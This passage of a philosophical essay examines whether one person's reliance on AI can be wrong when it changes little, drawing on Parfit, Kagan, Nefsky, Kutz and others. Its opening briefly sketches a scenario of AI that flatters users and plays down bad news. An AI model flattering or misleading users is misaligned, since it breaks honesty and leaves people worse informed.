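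Perhaps the most convincing version of this scenario starts with ordinary users. They come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down bad news, companies compete to supply it, and the minority who want truthful AI lose ground. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit the first step, because users preferred conversations with more potential to mislead them, but nobody has shown that the other steps would follow.

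### Telling personal reliance from institutional adoption

The effects of personal and institutional AI use are hard to separate while both are growing, so researchers would need places where one has changed without the other. For example, they could compare two hundred town councils that don't officially use AI, where in half the towns residents and councillors rely heavily on chatbots for political advice. If decisions in that half moved towards the chatbots' usual recommendations, and residents' own objections changed fewer decisions than before, that would be evidence that personal reliance reduces human influence on its own. If human influence fell only where councils had formally adopted AI, however much people used it at home, institutional use would be the more likely cause.

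An experiment would be more convincing than a comparison of towns, since towns with many keen AI users may differ from others in many ways. Researchers could randomly assign people either to delegate one kind of judgement to AI for a year or to keep making it themselves. Both groups would then review, without AI, an official recommendation that contained a serious mistake. If those who had delegated missed the mistake more often, or noticed it and let it pass, personal reliance on AI would have weakened a check on institutions. The Polish colonoscopy study is tentative evidence of such an effect, but only for one medical skill.

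## If one person's restraint changes nothing, can using AI be wrong?

If the analyst went back to writing her own report on Mondays, Stack Overflow would not recover and politicians would go on consulting chatbots. Whatever society is losing through AI, it would lose practically as much without her contribution. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem: if a harm would be just as great without one person's contribution, it is hard to say why her contribution is wrong. Their examples mostly come from pollution, voting and meat, but the same arguments can be tried on AI.

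### The torturers and the Sunday drive

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to his victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

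Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they used to, and he offers two explanations. The first is that each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which adds up to as much suffering as he once inflicted on a single victim. The second is that each torturer belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, whatever his own part adds. Parfit believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, but he prefers the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. It is close to the idea of complicity and, unlike the first, works even if no single act makes a difference.

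Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, doubts that ordinary acts do. His example is driving a gas-guzzling SUV for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. He surveyed the moral principles that might forbid the drive and found none he thought defensible. But he denies only that people are obligated to stay at home. According to a teaching outline of the paper, he allows that it is morally better not to drive wastefully. His position therefore leaves room for a weak moral reason to hold back, and someone who wants to clear the analyst completely would have to go further than he does.

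### A small chance of a large harm

When people say that an act makes no difference, they often mean that it very probably makes none. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the small remaining chance matters. He imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will come that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, her purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders, the same as if he ordered a new one after every sale. The size of the order doesn't change this average, because a larger order makes up for the smaller chance of triggering it.

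An invented case shows how this could apply to AI. The owner of a question-and-answer site plans to count its active answerers at the end of the year and close it if there are too few. Nobody else knows his minimum, which is equally likely to be any number from 20,001 to 30,000. One answerer now takes her own questions to a chatbot and is thinking of leaving the site. Suppose 25,000 others will stay. The count will be 25,001 if she stays and 25,000 if she leaves, so her departure closes the site only if the minimum is exactly 25,001. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000. She doesn't need to know exactly how many others will stay, because the chance is the same for any number from 20,000 to 29,999.

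Suppose users would lose 2 million hours if the site closed. The expected loss from her departure is that figure multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance that she causes the closure, which is 200 hours. This is also the average loss per departure, because the site is safe with 30,000 answerers and certain to close with 20,000, so the 10,000 departures in between together cause the loss of 2 million hours. If leaving saves her 50 hours of answering questions, the expected loss to others is four times her gain. Her departure will almost certainly do no harm, but on this view that doesn't justify it, just as driving drunk isn't justified by the fact that the driver will probably arrive safely.

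Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear engineers. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Engineers would be wrong to treat this chance as zero, because with many components and many days, a catastrophe soon becomes likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls this mistake "rounding to zero" in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021).

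In *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), Chappell answers a further objection from a later paper by Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong. They argue that climate harms are emergent, meaning they belong to a whole and not to its parts, just as oil is slimy but a single molecule of it is not. They also find it implausible that one extra molecule of oil makes an engine any less likely to fail. Chappell replies that the relevant effect is that of adding a molecule when many others are already there. For instance, an ice crystal needs at least 275 water molecules, so adding one to a group of 274 makes a crystal possible.

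*Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022) restates his reply in terms of probability. If a large drop of oil makes the engine 1 percentage point less likely to fail, at least one of its molecules must have some effect. Likewise, 10,000 departures raise the site's chance of closing from zero to 100 percent, so at least one of them must raise it by 1 in 10,000 or more.

### When the threshold is far away

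That argument proves that some departures carry a real risk, but not that hers does. Suppose the owner's minimum is still between 20,001 and 30,000, but the site has about 60,000 answerers and that number has hardly changed for years. Her departure could matter only if about half the others left in the same year. If the chance that her leaving causes the site to close is one in a billion, the expected loss is about seven seconds. If only 5,000 answerers remain, the owner will close the site whether or not she leaves.

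Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real markets are often like the site with 60,000 answerers. Kagan's answer is an attempt to defend consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts matter morally. Budolfson's counterexample is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them for heat. He would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that buying a shirt won't change how many he prints.

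Budolfson thinks meat is similar, because there are buffers between the shopper and the farm. Shops and wholesalers always have some unsold meat, which may end up as dog food, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land or grazing permits allow. Even a small buffer can absorb the effect of one person's choice if it is reliable.

Kagan agrees that if a customer learned that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, a 67th purchase would not add to the number ordered. But he thinks people hardly ever know such things, while Budolfson thinks they often know enough.

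Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that people can rely on a buffer only if they can predict what everyone else will do. If many people are changing their habits at once, a threshold that looks distant may not stay distant. This reply is especially convincing for AI, since anyone who assumed in 2022 that Stack Overflow had an enormous buffer was proved wrong within four years.

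But uncertainty alone doesn't restore the full 200 hours. If the answerer has no idea how many others will stay, so that every number from 0 to 99,999 is equally likely, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the number will fall in the range where her choice could matter.

| Other answerers who stay | Chance that her departure closes the site | Expected cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Some number from 20,000 to 29,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 hours |
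| Any number from 0 to 99,999, all equally likely | 1 in 100,000 | 20 hours |
| Almost certainly about 60,000 | 1 in a billion | 7 seconds |
| Certainly 5,000 | None | None |

Leaving saves her 50 hours, and the risk outweighs that gain only in the top row. In the second row she has a reason to stay, but it is weaker than her reason to leave. In the bottom row she has no reason to stay, and Budolfson defends the principle that nobody has to do something she knows would burden her and achieve nothing.

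The average share is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who knows nothing about where she stands relative to the threshold, but anyone who knows more should use what she knows. No one has estimated such a threshold for a real website or profession, so someone who answers questions on a shrinking site can't assume that her departure causes a loss of 200 hours, or that it causes none.

### Harms without a sharp threshold

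Some of the possible losses from AI don't happen at a definite moment. If people's writing is growing more alike, or members of a profession are forgetting how to work without AI, this is probably happening little by little. The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks that this kind of gradual change creates a deeper problem for Kagan. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, she holds that some acts have no chance of making a difference, though she believes they can still help. One of her examples is overfishing. There may be no exact number of fish below which a lake loses its healthy ability to restock itself, in which case no single catch causes that loss.

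In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell replies that the vagueness is in the word "healthy", not in the condition of the fish stock. Each fish caught, or every few, leaves the stock slightly less able to recover, so the harm can grow by small steps without any sharp line between a healthy stock and an unhealthy one.

To fit the question-and-answer site to this reply, suppose it never closes, but each departure makes 2 million users wait an extra 0.36 seconds for an answer. The total is again 200 hours, although nobody would notice the delay. Parfit describes a similar case in which a person who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. If driving saves him only ten minutes, he does more harm than good.

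It is less clear that a loss matters if nobody can notice it. Kagan doubts that pain can get worse without the victim feeling any difference. He argues that at least one of the torturers' switches must make a noticeable difference. The victim will say he is not in pain when no switches are on and that he is when a thousand are on, so somewhere in between, one more switch must change his answer.

Nefsky compares such cases to a machine that displays only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, the display will change somewhere near one kilovolt, but exactly when will probably depend on a random fluctuation, not the latest increase. Chappell answers in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* that, given the fluctuation, there was still a minimum voltage at which the display would have changed, so some increase made the difference, even if it was an earlier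 one. Similarly, the site's owner might decide whether to close it partly on his mood that day, but in any given mood he would close it if the number of answerers fell below a certain level.

Other philosophers disagree about whether every collective harm has a threshold. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings, but concludes that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that some cases have no threshold because their outcomes can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. He still thinks consequentialists can generally ask people to do their part.

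A commenter on Chappell's post gave a harder example, about fairness. If two people with equal claims divide millions of gallons of water and one gets an extra drop, it seems odd to call the division even slightly unfair, because the shares only need to be roughly equal. Chappell agreed that this case was more compelling, though he suspects that each drop makes the division very slightly less fair.

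Human influence over society may be like fairness in this respect. People might want citizens to have roughly enough say in how their country runs, without caring about every tiny change in that amount. If so, the expected-value argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment than for lost skills and knowledge, where much of the harm is wrong answers, missed diagnoses and wasted hours.

### From a university's electricity to a person's skills

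Some of these arguments already appear in the debate about AI. Half of *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (de Fine Licht, 2025) asks whether the difference one university can make gives it a strong moral reason to ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. De Fine Licht's main example is energy. He argues that companies train general-purpose models for everyone, so one university's policy would hardly affect how often they do it. He concludes that the university's contribution to climate change is "effectively zero", even counting a small increase in the risk of harm. He adds that universities acting together might be able to pressure AI companies.

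The point about training is a version of Budolfson's objection, and it is plausible. The appeal to smallness is weaker, because de Fine Licht compares the university's energy use with the world's. Whether the use is justified depends on how the harm it does compares with the benefit to the students, and dividing both by 20,000 to get one student's share does not change which is larger.

His verdict on energy therefore applies to a single person to the extent that buffers absorb her choice. It applies less well to lost skills, because their effects often fall on only a few people. Carbon dioxide from one data centre mixes into the whole atmosphere, but a mistake in the analyst's report directly affects her colleague. In the example with two analysts, each lost two hours when the other delegated, so one analyst's restraint saved the other two hours. Restraint may also make a difference for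 the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study, if AI did cause them to miss more growths, because a doctor who keeps her skill protects her own patients whatever other doctors do.

People in small groups may also know how close they are to a threshold. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that flashes yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. Real shops have no such light, but the analyst can see how many of her colleagues still check the figures by hand. The firm can do without her skill if five others have it, but if she is the last, losing it would leave nobody to check the AI.

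For losses spread across a whole profession or the internet, the analyst's position is closer to the university's. Someone else may also take her place if she holds back. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* argues that acts can fail to make a difference even if every impact counts, however tiny. Pre-emption here means that an act brings about what another act would otherwise have brought about.

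In the collaboration game of Baumann and colleagues, AI gets worse as more people use it, and one user's restraint can be pointless or worthwhile depending on the strength of this model collapse, *m*. When *m* is 2, someone else takes the place of any user who gives AI up. When *m* is 0.4, everyone already uses AI, so nobody can replace a user who stops. She loses 0.3 units of welfare by stopping, but others gain 0.6 in total. Her partner gains 0.2 from her better work, and the rest of the population shares 0.4 because the AI gets slightly better. In a population of a million, nobody would notice their share of that 0.4, but the total gain to others would still be twice her loss. The model's values are made up, so these figures don't measure how much good real users could do.

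### Influence on other people

One person's choice can also affect what others choose. De Fine Licht considers the worry that a university with lenient rules might help make AI use normal, which philosophers call a snowball effect. Other universities might relax their own rules to stay competitive, and graduates might take an uncritical attitude to AI into their jobs.

He gives three replies. Other universities might follow MIT or Harvard, but they would be unlikely to follow a less prestigious one. Students don't have to become uncritical if their university teaches them to question AI. Universities can also work to reduce the harms, for example by pressing companies to treat workers better.

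The reply about prestige applies to people too. A head of department who openly lets AI write her reports sets an example for the whole office, while someone who privately asks a chatbot for advice influences almost nobody. The analyst's influence is somewhere in between. Once her manager learns that a report can take one hour, he may expect her colleague to work as fast, which leaves the colleague less choice about whether to delegate.

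The analyst's influence on others could have a larger effect than her own use of AI. Suppose each person who delegates leads *r* others to do so on average. If *r* is less than 1, her decision eventually leads to 1/(1 − *r*) people delegating, including herself. If *r* is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so most of the effect is her own use. If *r* is 0.8, the total is 5, and four of the five are other people. Her influence has a larger effect than her own use whenever *r* is above 0.5.

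Nobody has measured *r* for AI use, and it probably varies widely. It may also be falling, since about half of US workers already use AI in their jobs and have less need of an example. If a colleague would have started next month anyway, her example only makes the delegation begin a few weeks earlier. Still, Kagan says that influence on others is often significant and "may be decisive". A person whose own use does negligible harm may therefore have better reason to be careful about what she encourages than about what she uses herself.

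A person's influence on others isn't always a reason to avoid AI. Hila expects open discussion to help groups keep checking AI's work. An analyst who has AI do the wording but shows her colleagues how she caught a wrong figure may do more for their skills than one who quietly writes everything herself.

### Tiny benefits count too

Anyone who counts harms too small to notice must also count benefits too small to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, which takes it to a thousand thirsty, wounded men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but Parfit thinks everyone ought to contribute. He also accepts that nobody has a reason to add a pint once the cart is full.

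AI use can spread small benefits in the same way. If a programmer uses AI to fix a slow free program that nobody else would have fixed, and a million people each save one second, the total is about 278 hours. That is more time than people lose when the answerer leaves, even in the top row of the table. A calculation that counted the harm to the question-and-answer site but not the time saved by the faster program would be biased against AI.

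However, adding up small benefits can lead to uncomfortable results. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* discusses Nefsky's example of a thousand torturers who share one victim and each get a pleasant back massage for taking part. Each massage seems to be worth more than one torturer's tiny addition to the pain, so an expected-value calculation would apparently justify taking part. Chappell replies that this depends on how long the pain lasts, and that one might give the victim extra weight because he is so much worse off.

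AI might save millions of people a few minutes each while a few patients go home with growths that a doctor should have found. Adding up the time saved doesn't settle whether it makes up for the missed growths. Someone who gives extra weight to the people who lose most will have a stronger reason to protect a doctor's skill than to keep a website's answers fast.

Even when the harms and benefits are of the same kind, one person's use of AI can be good or bad depending on how many others use it. In the collaboration game with *m* at 0.4, each additional user makes the population as a whole better off until 62.5 percent use AI, and worse off after that. The expected-value argument would therefore give early users a moral reason to use AI and later users a moral reason not to. To apply it, real users would need to know which group they are in, and nobody has measured *m* for any task.

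## Can taking part be wrong even when it makes no difference?

Someone who stops answering questions on a large, stable website does almost no expected harm, so if only consequences mattered, leaving would not be wrong. Yet many people feel uneasy about joining a harmful trend when their own part changes nothing, and philosophers have tried to justify that unease in four main ways. They argue that she may be complicit in what a group does, help to bring about an outcome that her own act doesn't decide, leave others to do her share of the work, or act in a way she couldn't want everyone to act.

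### Complicity and joint projects

Parfit blames each torturer in his example for belonging to a group that together causes great suffering. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this leaves open who belongs to the group. A torturer whose switch makes no difference can say that the other 999 do the harm and that he isn't one of them.

Nefsky considers an answer from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people act together when each intends to do her part in a project and they have roughly the same project in mind. Someone who fills a bucket with water while her friends build a sandcastle is taking part if she means the water for the castle, but not if she plans to pour it over a friend's head. Kutz calls everyone who takes part an "inclusive" author of what the group does, who can truthfully say "we did it". He holds her accountable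 for the results, even unintended ones, whether or not her own part affected them.

In Kutz's example, two friends go on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but it was her picnic too, so she owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology. Nefsky points out that this kind of accountability doesn't show that anyone ought to have acted differently. A defender of Kutz can reply that the friend who fetched the drinks had no reason to expect any damage, but that someone who can see that a project will do harm ought to stay out of it, because otherwise the harm will be partly hers.

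This is most convincing when people knowingly work together. Suppose the retailer asks ten analysts to spend a month correcting an AI's drafts so that it can dismiss the staff who check figures, and everyone expects serious mistakes to follow. Nine analysts would be enough, so the tenth changes nothing by joining in, but she would still be one of the group that made the dismissals possible.

On an ordinary Monday, though, the analyst intends to finish her report in an hour, and nobody is trying to make analysts forget their skills, so on Kutz's account she isn't complicit in that loss. Kutz calls such harms "unstructured". But she does share the project of keeping the firm informed. If a wrong figure from the AI leads the retailer to close a healthy shop, everyone who works on the reports is accountable to some degree, including the colleague who writes hers by hand.

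### Do AI users share a project?

Most AI use is a matter of separate, private choices. Two strangers who consult a chatbot on the same evening share no aim, and neither needs to know the other exists. Paying the same company doesn't give them a shared aim, since each only means to buy a service.

A person who opts to share her conversations so that a company can improve its model comes closer to joining a joint project, because she intends to contribute to something along with others. Kutz holds people accountable for unintended results, so this user would be partly accountable if the improved model made people more dependent, and could take some credit if it helped them learn. A department that agrees to delegate all its reports to AI fully has a joint project. Complicity is therefore a more serious charge against people who plan or promote AI adoption together than against someone who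 uses a chatbot alone.

People can work together to limit a harm even if they never set out together to cause it. Drivers can drive less as their part in limiting climate damage, and analysts could agree to keep using their own skills. But the inefficacy problem then returns, because if writing one report without AI does nothing to preserve the profession's skills, it is hard to see how writing it could be anyone's part in preserving them. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem.

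Solidarity alone doesn't explain why the analyst should write the report herself, because she could delegate it and show solidarity by adding a line to her emails in support of human writing. If every analyst did that, the skill would still disappear. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this the disconnect problem. A solution has to favour the particular acts that would prevent the harm if enough people did them.

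In that paper she mainly criticizes a newer account by Wieland and van Oeveren, which does not require any intention. They hold that a person takes part by adding to something, such as greenhouse gas in the air, that causes harm or benefit once enough others add to it. The analyst might then be taking part in her profession's loss of skill, whatever she intended.

Nefsky's counterexample involves two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and a third has only a quarter. Whatever the other two put in, the quarter can't buy an extra bar. The third passer-by would take part by inserting it, since it would add to the money in the machine, but she has no moral reason to do so. The account also makes taking part too easy, because someone with a pint of water for the thirsty men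 would take part just as much by giving a single drop as by giving all of it.

Nefsky adds that it matters whether the outcome is still open. If a reliable machine were going to fill the water cart anyway, people would have less reason to give up their pints, but on Wieland and van Oeveren's account they would have just as much reason.

Those who appeal to complicity can reply that people sometimes ought to keep out of a harm they can't prevent. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who can take a job in chemical weapons research and knows that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Many people think George has a strong reason to refuse. Nefsky allows that such reasons may exist, but thinks they are separate from the problem of how to avoid harms that people can still prevent. If so, complicity might give an answerer a reason not to abandon a site that will close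 whatever she does, but it wouldn't explain why she should help save one that might survive.

### Helping without deciding the outcome

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference between one outcome and another. A vote for a candidate who wins by thousands can still have helped her win. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the two conditions that must hold at the time of the act:

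1. The outcome may fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome may happen at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates them with a sinking ship whose passengers scoop out water with buckets. If pumps that cannot fail will start just in time, the ship is safe anyway and no bucketful helps, even if the passengers get all the water out before the pumps start. Without the pumps, each bucketful could help, although no single one decides whether the ship sinks.

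On this view, the reason to act is stronger when more is at stake, when the person's contribution is larger, and when the outcome is less certain. The account works best for AI dependence in a small group. Suppose the analyst's office needs several people who can spot a wrong figure, and nobody knows whether enough of them will stay in practice. She helps to preserve that ability by writing some of her own reports, even if the office turns out to have had enough skilled people without her. Her contribution is tiny across the whole profession, but she still has some reason to make it while the outcome is uncertain. That holds even if the loss has no sharp threshold, a case in which Nefsky thinks arguments from expected value may fail.

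Asker replies that the helping account fails by the standards Nefsky applies to its rivals, and draws three conditions from them:

- **Weightiness:** the reason must be strong enough that a small gain in pleasure or convenience doesn't easily outweigh it.
- **Generalizability:** the account must find such a reason in every case of concern.
- **Connectedness:** the reason must favour the specific type of act that could collectively bring about or prevent the outcome.

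Asker argues that helping can't meet the first two together. In complex cases such as meat and climate change, laws and new technology may matter far more than shoppers, and too few shoppers may change their habits in time. Someone who skips a chicken dinner then has only a small chance of making a small contribution. The analyst's profession looks similar, since employers' training budgets probably matter more to it than what she does on Mondays. Such a small chance of helping would give her only a slight reason, which three free hours would easily outweigh.

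Nefsky can say that a person who doesn't know how little she can contribute still has a reason from her own point of view. Asker accepts this only if the person has good grounds for thinking that her act could help. Otherwise people could give themselves strong moral reasons by staying ignorant.

The problem with connectedness is that nobody has a principled way to say which acts belong to the relevant type. If the type is "giving water", it includes giving one drop, and a drop from each person wouldn't relieve anyone's thirst. If the type is "giving a pint", it excludes giving nine-tenths of a pint. Similarly, an analyst who rewrites one sentence of an AI draft has done some unaided writing, but if every analyst did only that, the profession would still lose the skill.

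The natural reply is that larger contributions give stronger reasons. Asker agrees that this "goes a long way" towards solving the problem, but not all the way. Asker accepts helping as a partial solution for cases that depend mainly on what individuals do. Other cases may need other accounts. *What is the point of helping?* (2019) goes further, arguing that even if people have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

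Asker's compromise suits AI dependence well. The analyst has a substantial reason to help in an office where she holds a large part of the remaining skill, but only a weak one as a member of a profession or a user of the internet.

### Leaving the work to others

Another philosopher, Garrett Cullity, argues that when a group ought to achieve something together, it is unfair for some members to leave the work to the rest. In an example from Jonathan Glover, eight people need to push a car up a hill, though six could manage it. If two sit and watch, the other six have to push harder.

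The analyst and her colleague check each other's reports. Once the analyst delegates to AI, she still benefits from her colleague's careful checking but no longer gives the same in return. This is free-riding, and the colleague can complain about it even if the firm never notices a drop in quality.

If the colleague already delegates too, the complaint disappears. Cullity accepts that before a joint effort has started, nobody takes advantage of anyone by staying out of it. The fairness complaint therefore applies only when others are keeping up a cooperative practice. Nefsky regards this as a serious gap, because fairness then doesn't explain why anyone should go first. Another problem is that as more people delegate work to AI, fewer remain for a new delegator to treat unfairly, so the duty of fairness weakens as the loss grows.

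Perhaps the group's obligation gives each person some reason to contribute from the start, and that reason becomes a duty once enough others join in. Nefsky doubts that this is true unless the person's effort is useful. She imagines a man called Small, who is as strong as a two-year-old and makes no difference to the car however hard he pushes. Pushing can't be his fair share of the work because it contributes nothing. This objection is weak in the office case because the analyst's checking saves her colleague time.

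Free-riders are harder to find on a large public site. A programmer who reads Stack Overflow for years without posting an answer benefits from other people's effort, but the volunteers publish their answers for anyone to use and don't ask readers to contribute in return. By contrast, someone who promised to take turns moderating a forum and then left the work to the others would be treating them unfairly.

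### What if everyone did that?

People often argue that taking part is wrong by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Immanuel Kant turned a similar thought into a test. An act is right only if the person could will that everyone adopt its maxim, which is the plan behind the act. As Nefsky explains it, a maxim can fail this test either because nobody could act on it successfully in a world where everyone had it, or because willing such a world conflicts with something else a rational person must will.

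Suppose the analyst sends off an AI draft unchecked because she expects her colleagues to catch the mistakes. Her plan depends on others not doing the same, because if everyone did, nobody would be catching mistakes. Having AI draft the report to save time is different, because everyone could save time that way at once. That plan could still conflict with something else she must want, perhaps that somebody remains able to check the figures.

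The verdict depends heavily on how one describes the maxim. Becoming a dentist isn't wrong, even though nobody would grow food if everyone did it. A dentist's real plan is to do useful work that suits her, and everyone could adopt that plan. The analyst can similarly defend herself by saying that she delegates only while enough other people can check the figures. If everyone kept to that condition, people would stop delegating before the skill disappeared.

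This defence works only if she knows what the others are doing. Ten analysts who each delegate because the other nine can check may all lose the skill in the same year. To make sure someone can still check, they would have to agree on who stays in practice.

Nefsky thinks the superfluity problem arises for Kantians too. They could most obviously condemn a man who keeps his pint of water by saying that his maxim is to refuse help to people in need, but that describes what he does only if the pint would help them. She concludes that Kantians, too, must first show that a single contribution can be useful. Her objection is weaker in the case of the unchecked draft, because the analyst's plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, whether or not this week's draft contains a mistake.

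### Would the same principle forbid computers?

In the other half of his paper on universities, de Fine Licht considers whether arguments from complicity and universalisation could justify banning generative AI even if a ban would change nothing. The wrongs he discusses are mainly exploitative labour and environmental damage, but his replies apply more widely.

De Fine Licht argues that the wrongdoing isn't essential to AI, since companies could treat their workers better, and tools built on freely available models are further removed from the original wrong. A university's response should also suit its main task, education. For example, it could give students vetted tools and want every other university to do the same.

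His most ambitious argument is that if avoiding complicity requires a ban on chatbots, it requires a ban on computers too, because the materials in computers and servers also come from supply chains that involve exploitation and environmental damage. The university could hardly function without computers. He treats this as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that rejects a principle because it has absurd consequences.

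The argument refutes only the strict principle that taking part in a wrong is always forbidden. It would be absurd to require a university to give up computers, but not to think it has some reason to do without them, which its need to teach and do research outweighs. That reason could still lead the university to keep its computers longer or choose its suppliers carefully, and it could also count against careless use of chatbots. De Fine Licht's own premises allow for reasons that others can outweigh, so his conclusion against bans is compatible with the weaker principle that we have some reason not to take part in a wrong.

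It is also easier to be consistent when the worry is dependence. A rule against adding to harmful dependence wouldn't rule out calculators, since depending on them is harmless. The analyst can keep using her spreadsheet and still refuse to delegate her judgement about the figures.

### The comparison with veganism

Some people who refuse chatbots compare themselves to vegetarians or vegans. *Generative AI vegetarianism* (Boots, 2026) credits the idea of being "AI vegan" to a 2022 blog post by Simon Willison and mentions a similar 2025 article by David Joyner. Boots calls himself a generative AI vegetarian, meaning that he avoids such tools as much as he can in daily life. He turns off AI features, doesn't share AI-generated articles or pictures, and chooses software without AI where possible. He doesn't object to spellcheckers or spam filters.

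His reasons include the loss of skill and critical thinking, harm to collaborative projects such as Wikipedia, and the risk that organisations become unable to leave a supplier. He says one or two reasons are enough. He presents his refusal as a lifestyle choice, doesn't judge people who enjoy AI, and criticises only institutions that adopt it at scale. He also finds it easier to refuse AI altogether than to keep deciding which uses are acceptable. Refusing altogether is a sensible precaution if habits spread from harmless tasks to harmful ones, as they do in the model by Baumann and colleagues.

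Others put more weight on responsibility. In *Should Vegans Use AI?*, Tennberg argues against generative AI from within veganism, which stresses individual responsibility and uses boycotts. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) is by someone who felt drawn to AI because so many peers found it useful, and who refuses to add to this "mass effect". The writer argues that even a perfectly ethical user can't guarantee that the people she influences will be ethical too.

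The comparison with eating meat can also support moderate use of AI. At the end of *This isn't a post about eating meat*, Kaplan-Moss says the whole post has been about AI. He accepts most arguments against eating meat but blames much of the damage on how society produces meat. He still eats it because he enjoys it, but he eats less, buys from neighbours whose farms he can visit, and doesn't criticise people who choose differently.

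Eating meat is an imperfect comparison for AI dependence. Animals are harmed before anyone eats the meat, and buyers pay for that harm, whereas using AI itself weakens the user's skill. A free chatbot can therefore dull the analyst's skill as much as one she pays for. Also, even an occasional steak comes from an animal that someone killed, while an analyst who delegates one report a month may lose no skill. This second difference favours Kaplan-Moss's approach of cutting down over abstaining completely. Abstaining from all AI would also be very difficult because, as Ethical Globe's *Should we pursue AI Veganism or harness AI for animal freedom?* points out, AI already filters email, guides drivers and helps banks detect fraud.

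### Bowman on users and the industry

The computer scientist William Bowman finds most ethical arguments about AI hard to assess because people don't state their moral assumptions, so he begins *Against Vibes Part 2* with his own. He assumes that people must not cause harm but have no duty to cause pleasure, and that harms and pleasures can't be added up or traded for one another. He also assumes that people are responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee, and that no choice is unethical if every option causes harm.

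On this basis he rejects the claims that electricity use, copyright, poor output or lost jobs make it wrong in general to use a generative model. The one argument he accepts is about the AI industry's power, which he says it is gaining at the expense of workers and using to do harm. But he doubts that individual users add to this power, even if they pay, because investors and lenders supply most of the industry's money and many subscriptions lose money. He thinks the industry would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it.

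Bowman concludes that people have no general duty to avoid generative models but do have a duty to deny the industry power. People give the industry power when they use its products uncritically, repeat its claims or help spread its tools. He tries to meet this duty by teaching people about the technology, working on university policy and mostly refusing to pay. He still uses some commercial models that he gets free as a faculty member.

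His claim about a worldwide boycott is hard to believe, because investors fund AI companies expecting people to use the products. In an addendum he concedes that mere use may produce data that attract investment, and calls this argument "pretty compelling". The concession weakens his defense of everyday use. He holds that an act that causes harm is unethical "no matter how small" the harm is, so he can permit everyday use only if it does no harm at all.

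If the analyst's delegation takes two hours of her colleague's time and she could write the report herself without harming anyone, then by Bowman's standard she acts wrongly, however much time she saves. The same would be true if her colleague lost only eleven seconds. If the analyst needs the time to look after a sick parent, both options cause harm and his principles give her no guidance. Most people would want to compare the harms in such a case, but Bowman refuses to.

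Bowman takes an even stricter position in another addendum. He had not considered that using a model might harm the user by stunting her learning. He now finds that argument convincing and sees no reason why harming oneself shouldn't count as unethical. On that view, the analyst could be acting wrongly even if nobody else lost any time.

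## Do people owe it to themselves, or to those who rely on them, to do the work themselves?

If letting one's own abilities decline can be wrong in itself, as Bowman came to think, it can be wrong however many other people delegate. A student who has a chatbot write her essay misses the practice whether or not her classmates do the same. Duties to people who rely on the work don't depend on what others do either. An analyst who sends a misleading report wastes her colleague's time even if everyone else's reports are sound. In both cases, if there is a wrong, one person's act is enough to commit it, so the inefficacy problem doesn't arise in its usual form.

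A smaller version of the problem can arise within one person's life, though. The analyst lost her skill over about fifty Mondays, and no single Monday made much difference. Anyone who says she owed it to herself to stay in practice still has to explain why it was wrong to delegate on a particular Monday.

### A Kantian case for writing one's own essays

Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, argue that students have a moral duty to write their own humanities papers. By this they mean papers in which students give or assess reasons for a substantial conclusion, for example that eating meat is wrong. The argument has three premises:

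1. Everyone has a duty to cultivate her humanity, because it is valuable for its own sake.
2. Someone who has a duty to cultivate something ought to take a good and unique opportunity to do so, unless she has a good reason to pass it up.
3. Writing one's own humanities papers is such an opportunity, and students usually have no good reason to pass it up.

It follows that students ought to write these papers themselves.

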